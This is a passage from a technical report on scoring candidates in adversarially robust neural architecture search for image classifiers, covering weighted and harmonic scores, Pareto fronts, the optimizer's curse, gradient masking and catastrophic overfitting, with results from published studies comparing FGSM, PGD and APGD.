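The relative weight of clean accuracy ($C$) and accuracy under attack ($A$) in $F_\beta$ depends on the candidate's values of both, so β = 4 does not always make clean accuracy four or sixteen times as important. Differentiating $F_\beta$ shows that a small gain in $C$ raises the score $\beta^2 (A/C)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in $A$. For NERO-Net's best candidate, this factor is 16 × (0.3325/0.8749)² ≈ 2.3, so one point of clean accuracy is worth about 2.3 points of accuracy under attack. If $A$ were a quarter of $C$, a point of either would be worth the same, and if $A$ were lower still, a point of $A$ would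 be worth more. With β = 1, a point of $A$ would be worth about seven points of $C$ for this candidate.

### Counting only images that were classified correctly before the attack

In NERO-Net's formula, $A$ is the accuracy under attack on only the images that the candidate classifies correctly before the attack. In this report, $A_c$ denotes that conditional accuracy and $A$ denotes the overall accuracy under attack, so $A = C \times A_c$. Devaguptapu and colleagues attack the whole test set, so their score differs from NERO-Net's both in the images it covers and in where it places β.

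Putting $A_c$ into a harmonic mean can rank the worse of two candidates higher. Suppose two candidates each classify 30% of all images correctly under attack. The first has a clean accuracy of 90%, so its $A_c$ is 0.33, and the second has a clean accuracy of 60%, so its $A_c$ is 0.50. The first is better because it does just as well under attack and much better without one. But with β = 1, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.55, because the second's lower clean accuracy leaves it fewer correct answers to lose. With β = 4, the first scores 0.82 and the second 0.59, so the better candidate ranks higher.

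The extreme case is again the network that labels every image "cat". With ten equally common classes, it has $C$ = 0.10 and $A_c$ = 1. The table compares it with a fragile but otherwise ordinary network.

| Network | $C$ | $A_c$ | $F_1$ | $F_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, fragile | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

With β = 1, a search would rank the useless constant network higher. Using overall accuracy under attack narrows the gap, but the constant network still scores higher, at 0.10 against 0.08. It classifies more attacked images correctly (10% against 4%), so the only way to rank it lower is to give clean accuracy more weight.

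NERO-Net's 90% limit on identical answers comes from a general rule that no single answer may make up more than $1 - 1/k$ of a candidate's answers, where $k$ is the number of classes. The same check rejects candidates whose training loss became infinite or undefined.

The check catches only near-constant networks. A network that labeled 85% of images "cat" would pass, and with 100 classes the limit would rise to 99%. The main protection is therefore the heavy weight on clean accuracy and a warm-up period in which the score is clean accuracy alone. The warm-up ends when the population's average score reaches 0.80, which took until generation 29 in the slowest of five runs.

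The best candidate's score usually fell sharply when the formula changed, because the early candidates had little resistance to FGSM. By the last generations, the best candidates averaged about 80% clean accuracy, and their $A_c$ had risen by more than 18 points. Late in the search, the score changed mainly with $A_c$, even with β = 4, because clean accuracy had stabilized.

### Pareto fronts

A search can also postpone choosing a weight until the end. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. The search returns the whole front, and the designer picks from it.

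Consider three candidates that a search has attacked with FGSM. The last column shows what a stronger attack would find.

| Candidate | Clean accuracy (%) | Under FGSM (%) | Under a stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 | 46 |
| Q | 85 | 58 | 35 |
| R | 84 | 55 | 51 |

Under FGSM, Q dominates R, so the front consists of P and Q. A weighted sum would rank P first if the weight on clean accuracy were above 62%, and Q first otherwise. The front keeps both, which shows the designer the choice between five points of clean accuracy and eight points under FGSM. A front can also include candidates that no weighted sum would rank first. For example, a fourth candidate with 87% clean accuracy and 52% under FGSM would be on this front, but P or Q would have a higher sum at any weight.

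But a Pareto front doesn't correct errors in $A$. Under the stronger attack, P dominates Q, and the true front consists of P and R. The search has already discarded R, so the designer can't recover it by choosing a different weight.

Most searches of this kind use an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which sorts the population into fronts. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second contains those that nothing dominates once the first front is removed, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next generation from the first front downwards. If only part of a front fits, it keeps the candidates farthest from their neighbours, so that the population covers a range of trade-offs.

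*Tiny Adversarial Mulit-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021) uses NSGA-II with clean accuracy and accuracy under attack as separate objectives. Mousavi and colleagues apply NSGA-II to their predicted accuracies and limit how much computation the network may need. They want a single network at the end, so they have to choose the one on the Pareto front with the best balance between the two accuracies.

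Measurement noise affects Pareto fronts too. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that settings on the front for validation data may not be on the front for test data. Some candidates are on the front only because they scored well by chance on the validation images.

In *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022) scored candidates by their clean error and their error under FGSM on a fifth of the validation images. A three-day search using only these measurements returned a Pareto front of 13 candidates. When they remeasured the 13 on all the validation images, only 4 were still on the front.

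The full method adds a third objective, a prediction of the equally weighted sum of the clean error and the error under attack on all the images. Two versions returned 91 and 43 candidates, and 8 of each remained after remeasuring. Noise doesn't explain all of that drop, because with a third objective a candidate can be on the front without being especially good on the other two. Remeasuring on more images removes candidates that reached the front by luck, but it doesn't help if the attack is too weak.

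### Joint losses in gradient-based search

Searches based on DARTS use a supernet in which each edge carries a weighted mixture of all the possible operations. They adjust the mixture weights α by gradient descent instead of scoring candidates one by one, then keep the operation with the largest weight on each edge. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with α. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so these searches combine losses instead of accuracies.

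Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, call their method RNAS. It minimises

$$L(m(x), y) + \lambda \max_{x'} f\big(m(x'), m(x)\big),$$

where $m$ is the supernet, $L$ is the ordinary loss on clean images, and $f$ measures how far the output moves when an allowed alteration $x'$ replaces the clean image $x$. They set λ to 1. The second term doesn't involve the correct label, so it would be zero for a supernet that gave the same output for every image. Only the first term makes the answers correct.

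One version of RNAS uses ten steps of PGD to search for the worst $x'$. A faster version replaces the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, which cuts the search time by almost 90%. Zhu and colleagues then adversarially trained the architectures that the two versions found and compared them with the one from plain DARTS, which has no robustness term.

| Search | Clean accuracy (%) | Under FGSM (%) | Under PGD-20 (%) |
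|---|---|---|---|
| RNAS with PGD | 86.30 | 59.59 | 52.65 |
| RNAS with random noise | 85.42 | 55.36 | 47.52 |
| Plain DARTS | 85.17 | 58.74 | 50.45 |

The search that used random noise found a less robust architecture than a search that ignored robustness. This is probably because random changes to thousands of pixel values largely cancel out, whereas the changes in an attack are chosen to add up, so a network can be insensitive to noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

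Ou and colleagues object to fixed weights like λ because the result depends heavily on the value chosen. A step that lowers the sum of two losses can also raise one of them. In their method, ARNAS, the search recomputes the weights at every step. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to α, and $g_2$ the gradient of the loss on attacked images multiplied by λ. ARNAS chooses the γ between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible:

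$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \| \gamma g_1 + (1-\gamma) g_2 \|^2 .$$

For example, take $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their sum, (2, 1), has an inner product of −1 with $g_2$, so a small step against the sum would lower the clean loss but raise the loss under attack. The formula gives γ = 5/17 and a combined gradient of about (0.18, 0.71). Its inner product with each gradient is about 0.53, so a small step against it lowers both losses. If no direction lowers both, the shortest combination is zero and the search stops. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) uses this technique in the second stage of its search to raise accuracy without losing the robustness already gained.

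This method still requires choosing a weight, λ, which Ou and colleagues set to 0.1. In a fixed sum, a small λ makes the loss under attack matter less, but here it usually makes it matter more. Whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the combined gradient has the same inner product with $g_1$ and $g_2$. Since $g_2$ is a tenth of the unscaled gradient under attack, a small step lowers the loss under attack ten times as much as the clean loss. This ratio is only approximate in practice because they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each component of the step.

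Ou and colleagues compared ARNAS with a version that used a fixed weight. After adversarial training, the ARNAS architecture had a clean accuracy of 85.92%, compared with 85.04% for the fixed-weight architecture, and it was also more accurate under PGD-20. This is weak evidence for recomputing the weights, since they report only one fixed-weight result and a different fixed weight might have done as well.

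## Why the highest score under one attack can mislead

A score that includes accuracy under attack inherits the errors of the attack, however it weighs clean accuracy. For candidate $i$, let $R_i$ be its robust accuracy and $A_i$ its accuracy under the attack proxy, the one attack whose result stands in for robust accuracy during the search. Then

$$A_i = R_i + g_i, \qquad g_i \ge 0,$$

where the gap $g_i$ is the share of images that survive the attack although some other allowed alteration would fool the network.

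The gap varies widely between networks. In the earlier example of five published networks, APGD left a gap of at least 0.7 points for network C and at least 89 points for network E. These are minimums because AutoAttack also misses some adversarial images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

The search picks the candidate with the highest $A$, which is the highest sum of robust accuracy and gap. Call this winner $w$, and call the most robust candidate $b$. Since $A_w \ge A_b$,

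$$R_b - R_w \;\le\; g_w - g_b .$$

So the search loses at most the difference between the two gaps in robust accuracy. But whenever it picks a less robust candidate over the most robust one, the winner has the larger gap. If $b$ has 50% robust accuracy and a gap of 2 points, a candidate with 45% can only win if its gap is at least 7 points. The more candidates the search scores, the more likely it is to find a less robust candidate with a gap large enough to win.

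### Sampling noise and the optimizer's curse

The search also can only estimate $A$, because it attacks a limited number of images. Its measured score is $S_i = A_i + e_i$, where the sampling error $e_i$ is zero on average. With $N$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$, which gives the 1.6 points mentioned earlier for 1,000 images at 50% accuracy.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ now be the candidate with the highest measured score and $b$ the one with the highest $A$. Then

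$$S_w - A_w \;\ge\; S_w - A_b \;\ge\; S_b - A_b .$$

The first step holds because $A_b \ge A_w$, and the second because $S_w \ge S_b$. The last term is one fixed candidate's sampling error, which averages zero, so the winner's error averages at least zero.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 3.24 for 1,000 options. If a search tested 1,000 equally robust candidates, each on its own set of 1,000 images, the winner's score would be about five percentage points too high.

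Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the corrected overestimate is 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22. In this case, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

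Searches normally test every candidate on the same images, which also tends to make the winning score less inflated because the candidates' errors are more alike. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen estimate is right on average.

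Testing candidates on the same images makes their errors only partly correlated. Suppose all 1,000 candidates have 50% accuracy and any two of them disagree on 20% of the images. The correlation between their errors is then 0.6, and the winner's score is about 3.2 points too high, compared with 5 if the errors were uncorrelated. This selection bias grows with each additional candidate the search tests on the same images, because each one is another chance to fit the peculiarities of those images.

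Using 10,000 images reduces the bias in this example to about one point, and testing the winning architecture on images the search never used removes it.

Using more images or new images doesn't change the gap between accuracy under FGSM and robust accuracy. More images make the measurement of accuracy under FGSM more precise, but it still doesn't measure robust accuracy. A network whose gradients are useless to FGSM on the images used in the search will almost certainly resist FGSM on new images too.

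### Selecting on an imperfect measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, two of which require only selection. In "regressional" Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. In "extremal" Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for.

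The regressional case is mild, and a short derivation shows how mild. Suppose that $R$ and $A$ have a joint normal distribution across the candidates, with correlation $r$, means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_A$, and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_A$. Candidates with a given $A$ then have an average robust accuracy of

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid A] = \mu_R + r\,\sigma_R\,\frac{A - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Among $n$ independently drawn candidates, the highest $A$ lies on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_{1000} \approx 3.24$ as before. The winner's expected robust accuracy is therefore

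$$\mathbb{E}[R_w] = \mu_R + r\, m_n\, \sigma_R .$$

A search with a perfect measure would pick the most robust candidate, whose expected robust accuracy is $\mu_R + m_n \sigma_R$. So the actual search achieves a fraction $r$ of the possible gain over a random choice.

For example, let robust accuracy average 45% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and let the gap between the score under one attack and robust accuracy vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The correlation between score and robust accuracy is $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 0.89$. Among 1,000 candidates, the most robust has about 54.7% robust accuracy and the one with the highest score has about 53.7%, so choosing by score loses only about one point. The top scorer's gap is about 2.2 points above average, which inflates its score but does little harm to the choice.

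In this model, a larger search helps whenever $r$ is positive. Scoring 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected robust accuracy by about two points.

This depends on the tails of the distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, goal plus error, with other error distributions. If the errors are normal, optimising the measure does little damage. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Gaps can't follow a true power law, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a few gaps of 50 points among many of 2 or 3 have the same effect.

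### Five bad candidates in a thousand

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates, and the attack proxy ranks 995 of them in the right order. The other five have the lowest robust accuracy, but the attack fails on them, so the proxy ranks them as the top five. The table gives the squared rank differences for Spearman's ρ.

| Candidates | True ranks | Ranks under the proxy | $d$ | Sum of $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
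| 5 on which the attack fails | 996–1,000 | 1–5 | 995 | 4,950,125 |
| 995 others | 1–995 | 6–1,000 | 5 | 24,875 |

The squared differences add up to 4,975,000, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4{,}975{,}000}{1000 \times (1000^2 - 1)} \approx 0.970 .$$

The proxy orders 99% of all pairs correctly, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.98, but the search is certain to pick one of the five worst candidates because the proxy ranks them highest. If only one bad candidate were misranked this way, the search would still pick it, and Spearman's ρ would be 0.994.

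Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.97 yields 97% of the available gain. This prediction fails here because the five huge gaps do not fit a normal distribution of errors.

Checking the proxy on a random sample would probably not reveal the problem. If researchers draw 50 of the 1,000 candidates and run AutoAttack on them, there is a 77% chance that the sample contains none of the five, in which case they would measure a perfect correlation.

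A larger search also makes this failure more likely. If one candidate in 200 has a hidden gap of this kind, a search that scores 10 random candidates has a 5% chance of including at least one. With 100 candidates the chance is 39%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. This is extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly describes how typical options are safe, but optimising too hard leads away from them. An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it creates new candidates by slightly changing the highest scorers, and many of the descendants will probably share the flaw.

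### How a network defeats an attack without being robust

Such candidates can arise through gradient masking. Most of what researchers know about it comes from hand-designed defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference that had all resisted gradient attacks in their designers' tests. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

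Athalye and colleagues found three causes. One was that some networks had missing or wrong gradients. One defence replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones showing which thresholds the value exceeded. This output changes only at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the forward pass normally but used a smooth approximation of this step to compute gradients. Without added adversarial training, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

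Other networks had random gradients because they altered the image or their own layers randomly on each run. The gradient from one run does little to predict the next, but averaging over many runs restores a useful direction. The remaining cause was very deep computation, such as feeding an image through a network repeatedly, which made gradients shrink to nothing or explode.

Gradients can also vanish in an ordinary network that is very confident. The four-pixel classifier from the first section has weights (1, −2, 2, −1) and a score of $s = 0.1$ for "cat", and FGSM fools it with a budget of 0.05. Multiplying all four weights by 2,000 keeps the sign of $s$ the same for every image, so the classifier gives the same answers and is just as vulnerable. But $s$ is now 200, and the gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor $1/(1+e^{s})$, which is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive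 number in single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. Accuracy under FGSM now equals clean accuracy, although the altered image that FGSM found before still fools the classifier.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained six models to tell marked from empty bubbles on scanned ballots, using standard training and no defence. PGD and APGD failed against the three convolutional networks (a small three-layer one, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) because numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. Some images were still classified correctly even with no limit on the perturbation. The attacks worked once the researchers replaced the loss with a two-class version of the one that Croce and Hein had designed for very confident networks.

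Mahmood and colleagues believe that every earlier case of gradient masking came from a defence. Their case matters for architecture search because their models had no defence and the masking depended on the type of model. A search that scored their six models with PGD could have favoured the convolutional networks because of masked gradients rather than greater robustness. However, masking may be rarer on CIFAR-10, because telling a filled bubble from an empty one is an easy two-class task on which networks become extremely confident.

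A search space can also contain options that mask gradients more directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* about layers that round their values to a few levels, layers that add randomness, and saturating activation functions, whose output levels off for large inputs. None of the five operations in NAS-Bench-201 rounds values or adds randomness. A search that also chooses activation functions or numerical precision runs a greater risk of gradient masking.

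Some design choices that affect gradients also affect true robustness, so excluding all of them from the search would go too far. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with a family of smooth activation functions and varied how sharply the functions bend. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell outside that range. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this, because AutoAttack includes Square, an attack that needs no gradients. So if two candidates with different activation functions differ by five points under FGSM, they may differ in true robustness, in how much FGSM overestimates it, or in both.

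Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight. Candidates in a search are normally trained with the same method and settings, so this distorts the ranking only if they mask gradients more in some architectures than in others.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM instead of PGD saves a lot of computation, which makes it attractive for a search that must train many candidates. But it can produce networks that resist FGSM but not stronger attacks. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked the resulting networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

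| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network collapses to 0% accuracy under PGD while it gets better at resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues think one cause is a lack of variety in the training images. FGSM from the clean image changes every pixel value by exactly the full budget, or not at all where the gradient is zero, so the network learns to resist only those changes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between zero and the full budget. A random start adds these intermediate values, but too large a step pushes the pixels back to the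 edge of the budget, and the collapse returns.

The collapse can't be detected from clean accuracy. The two collapsed networks have about the same clean accuracy as the one trained from a random start with the normal step, and higher than the one trained with PGD. A search that trains and scores its candidates with FGSM would therefore tend to rank a collapsed candidate near the top, whether it uses a weighted sum, a harmonic mean or a Pareto front.

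Wong and colleagues found that running five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch is enough to catch the collapse. Stopping at the first sudden drop saved part of the robustness but lost 14 points of clean accuracy, as the second row of the table shows.

A search that scores candidates with FGSM fits the architecture to FGSM, even though standard training can't cause this kind of overfitting because it never shows the network FGSM images. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used in its training, and the same reasoning applies to testing the selected architecture only with the attack used to select it.

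### Signs of gradient masking

Carlini and colleagues list several signs that a gradient attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Each sign comes from comparing two attacks when it is clear in advance which should do better.

If Square, random sampling or adversarial images made on another network succeed where PGD fails, PGD's gradients are probably misleading. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, and can also use gradients, so PGD should fool a network at least as often as these other attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks can have similar averages and still succeed on different images. The comparison is less reliable for randomised networks, which often defeat existing gradient-free attacks too.

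*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a related test on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one defence, replacing the gradient with random noise left the attack about as effective as before. The gradient therefore contained almost no useful information, and the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so many steps should fool the network on more images than one step does. If they don't, the attack may be stuck at a point where following the gradient no longer helps, or it may have no gradient to follow.

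This is easy to confuse with a convergence test, where the desired result is the opposite. Once an attack has enough steps, doubling them should barely change the accuracy. Passing the convergence test alone doesn't rule out gradient masking, because a network whose gradients are all zero would also pass. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method, nevertheless concludes from the small drop in accuracy under extra steps and restarts that its network has no masking. The accuracy under AutoAttack, which it also reports, is better evidence.

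The convergence test is still worth running, because the number of steps needed differs between networks. Extra steps hardly affected the networks that Guo and colleagues compared. But *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of steps from 10 to 500 and found that accuracy fell sharply for networks trained with two established methods, MART and UIAT, while a network trained with its own method largely kept its accuracy. A ten-step attack would have overstated the robustness of the MART and UIAT networks much more than that of the other network.

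**Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** With no limit on the changes, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every image should be breakable. Even a budget of 0.5 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The network must then give the same answer for all of them, so with ten equally common classes it is right for at most 10%. If accuracy is higher than that, the attack must have missed some adversarial images. The ballot networks failed this test. A network that labels every image "cat" is a harmless exception to the zero-accuracy rule, because it stays at 10% under any attack.

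A larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. If accuracy rises with the budget, or stays level while the network still classifies many images correctly, something is wrong with the attack.

Carlini and colleagues stress that passing such tests doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. A catastrophically overfitted network would pass if the tests used PGD, because PGD still reduces its accuracy to zero. Its weakness shows only in the difference between its accuracy under FGSM and under PGD, which a search that runs FGSM alone never measures.

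## Ranking errors among candidates trained on clean images

Standard training takes less compute than adversarial training and can't cause catastrophic overfitting. But FGSM can still overstate the robustness of some clean-trained networks far more than others.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

On CIFAR-10, Devaguptapu and colleagues compared five hand-designed networks with five found by architecture search. None of the searches optimized for robustness, and all ten networks had standard training. Every attack had a budget of 8/255. PGD took ten steps of 2/255, and APGD restarted from ten random points. They also ran FGSM from a random start, the variant that Wong and colleagues used for training.

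| Network | Design | FGSM (%) | FGSM, random start (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | searched | 66.08 | 56.16 | 11.10 | 9.82 |
| PC-DARTS | searched | 60.55 | 48.65 | 9.84 | 8.36 |
| P-DARTS | searched | 58.67 | 47.62 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| DARTS | searched | 58.53 | 45.03 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| DenseNet-169 | by hand | 53.53 | 49.47 | 26.21 | 24.35 |
| ResNet-18 | by hand | 52.43 | 48.33 | 24.27 | 23.13 |
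| VGG-16 | by hand | 52.42 | 46.16 | 20.03 | 18.63 |
| ProxylessNAS | searched | 51.73 | 58.38 | 3.22 | 4.24 |
| DenseNet-121 | by hand | 50.94 | 47.14 | 24.06 | 22.66 |
| ResNet-50 | by hand | 50.05 | 45.78 | 23.45 | 22.35 |

NSGA-Net, which was found by evolutionary search, scores about 13 points higher than DenseNet-169 under FGSM but about 15 points lower under PGD. Under PGD, all five hand-designed networks rank above all five searched ones. Under FGSM, the searched network ranks higher in 22 of those 25 pairs. Over all ten networks, Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is −0.28.

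The choice of attack also changes the winner under the harmonic score, which Devaguptapu and colleagues calculated only with PGD. The other rows below use their formula with their other results.

| Attack used in the score | NSGA-Net | DenseNet-169 | ProxylessNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.6 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| FGSM, random start | 71.1 | 65.0 | 73.1 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 41.1 | 6.2 |
| APGD | 17.8 | 38.7 | 8.1 |

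Each of these three networks scores best of all ten under at least one attack. Starting FGSM from a random point doesn't help, since ProxylessNAS then ranks first, though it ranks last under PGD.

APGD shows that NSGA-Net's robust accuracy is at most 9.8%, so FGSM overstates it by at least 56 points. FGSM overstates DenseNet-169's robust accuracy by at least 29 points. These results don't prove that DenseNet-169 is more robust than NSGA-Net, because APGD, like FGSM, gives only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might reduce both networks' robust accuracy to zero.

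An additional test by Devaguptapu and colleagues raises a doubt about the hand-designed networks. They made adversarial images on four of the networks and tried them on all ten. Every network's accuracy fell to between 8% and 14%. ResNet-18 scored about 9.6% on these images, compared with 24.3% under PGD. PGD has access to the network's weights, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much. Either PGD was far from the strongest possible attack, or something went wrong in the transfer test. The second seems more likely, because each network's accuracy was almost the same whichever network the images came from, and close to the 10% expected from guessing.

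FGSM did much better on two of the other datasets tested, Flowers-102 (8,189 flower photographs in 102 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes). The correlations below come from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Networks | ρ between FGSM and PGD | Best under FGSM | Its place under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.28 | NSGA-Net | 6th |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | −0.67 | NSGA-Net | 9th |
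| Flowers-102 | 9 | 0.80 | VGG-16 | 1st |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.85 | DenseNet-169 | 1st |

The network that ranks first under FGSM can rank either first or last under PGD, and someone who ran only FGSM could not tell which.

APGD is nominally a stronger attack than PGD, but on ImageNet it left ResNet-18 with 21.65% top-5 accuracy, while PGD left it with 2.41%. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. A likely explanation is that APGD programs usually skip images whose top answer is already wrong, and many of those images still count as correct in the top five.

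Devaguptapu and colleagues downloaded trained networks or trained them until they matched the published accuracy. Unlike candidates in a real search, the searched and hand-designed networks therefore differed in how they had been trained as well as in architecture. This may explain part of the disagreement between FGSM and PGD. The five searched networks on CIFAR-10 rank in the same order under both attacks. But among the four searched networks compared on CIFAR-100, NSGA-Net ranks first under FGSM and last under PGD.

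Clean accuracy wouldn't have been a better guide. Devaguptapu and colleagues also built networks from random cells in the DARTS search space. These averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD over four runs, though with a spread of 4.7 points. The three networks that searches had found in the same space reached only 7% to 10%, although their clean accuracy was about 1.5 points higher.

### A whole search space with one training recipe

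Jung and colleagues attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201. They used the weights that Dong and Yang had produced with 200 epochs of standard training, so the candidates differed only in their cells. They ran FGSM at eleven perturbation budgets and PGD, APGD and Square at seven, from 0.1/255 to 8/255. APGD took 100 steps and Square made 5,000 queries.

Architecture makes a large difference in these data, even between networks of the same size. Jung and colleagues examined the 408 networks whose cells contain exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. These networks all have the same number of parameters, but their accuracy, averaged over the attacks, ranged from about 21% to 40%. The best 20 tended to place one convolution after another instead of connecting the cell's input directly to its output with a single convolution.

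Because every network's results were already tabulated, Jung and colleagues could run many searches and compare each winner with the best network in the space. One method, local search, makes small changes to a cell and keeps those that improve the score. They ran it 100 times using clean accuracy as the score and 100 times using accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. Each run could look up at most 300 networks. The table gives the winners' average accuracy on CIFAR-10, with every attack at 1/255.

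| | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by clean accuracy | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Search guided by FGSM | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| Best in the space under that attack | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Share of the available gain | 97 | 40 | 13 | −3 |

The last row shows how much of the possible improvement over the clean-guided search the FGSM-guided search achieved. For APGD, it gained 23.18 − 18.74 = 4.44 points out of a possible 54.02 − 18.74 = 35.28, or 13%. The network it found was nearly the best under FGSM, modestly better than the clean-guided choice under APGD, and no better under Square. Its clean accuracy was also 0.8 points lower.

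The other three search methods gave similar results, achieving 42% to 93% of the available gain under FGSM but only 6% to 12% under APGD.

In these experiments, searching harder for high FGSM accuracy did not lower APGD accuracy. Random search guided by FGSM reached 67.25% under FGSM and 20.93% under APGD, and local search improved both by about two points. The architectures that local search selected were 0.14 points below the highest FGSM accuracy in the search space but 31 points below the highest APGD accuracy, so a longer search with the same score couldn't have closed much of that gap.

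The 13% probably makes FGSM look somewhat worse than it is. Each figure in the third row is the best result under one attack, so different columns can refer to different networks. The network with 54.02% under APGD may have much lower clean accuracy, or it may mask its gradients. If so, a designer who wanted a usable network had less than 35 points to gain. The 97% is slightly too high because the searches selected networks on the same test images used for the final FGSM figures.

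A stronger version of PGD would also have differed more from FGSM. Jung and colleagues pushed each image towards the least likely class, which is harder than pushing it towards any wrong class. They also kept the default step size of their attack library, Foolbox, which is a thirtieth of the budget. Over 40 steps, a pixel value could move only 1.3 times the budget in total, so the attack had little room to change direction. This helps explain why the architectures found by FGSM-guided search kept 48% accuracy under PGD but only 23% under APGD.

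### An architecture evolved against FGSM

Valentim and colleagues went further than Jung and colleagues by running a new search with FGSM and testing the winner after both standard and adversarial training. Each of the five NERO-Net runs started from the NSGA-Net architecture and evaluated 400 candidates. FGSM influenced the starting point as well as the selection, since Valentim and colleagues designed the search space around NSGA-Net partly because earlier studies, including the one by Devaguptapu and colleagues, had found it fairly resistant to FGSM.

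After the search, they trained the best candidate and the original NSGA-Net ten times each with 350 epochs of standard training, then ten times each with 200 epochs of adversarial training using seven-step PGD. The table gives average results on the CIFAR-10 test set. The percentages under attack count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The first attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and those marked L2 limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5.

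| Attack | Standard: NSGA-Net | Standard: NERO-Net | Adversarial: NSGA-Net | Adversarial: NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55 | 93.47 | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| FGSM | 39.73 | 47.88 | 64.93 | 60.09 |
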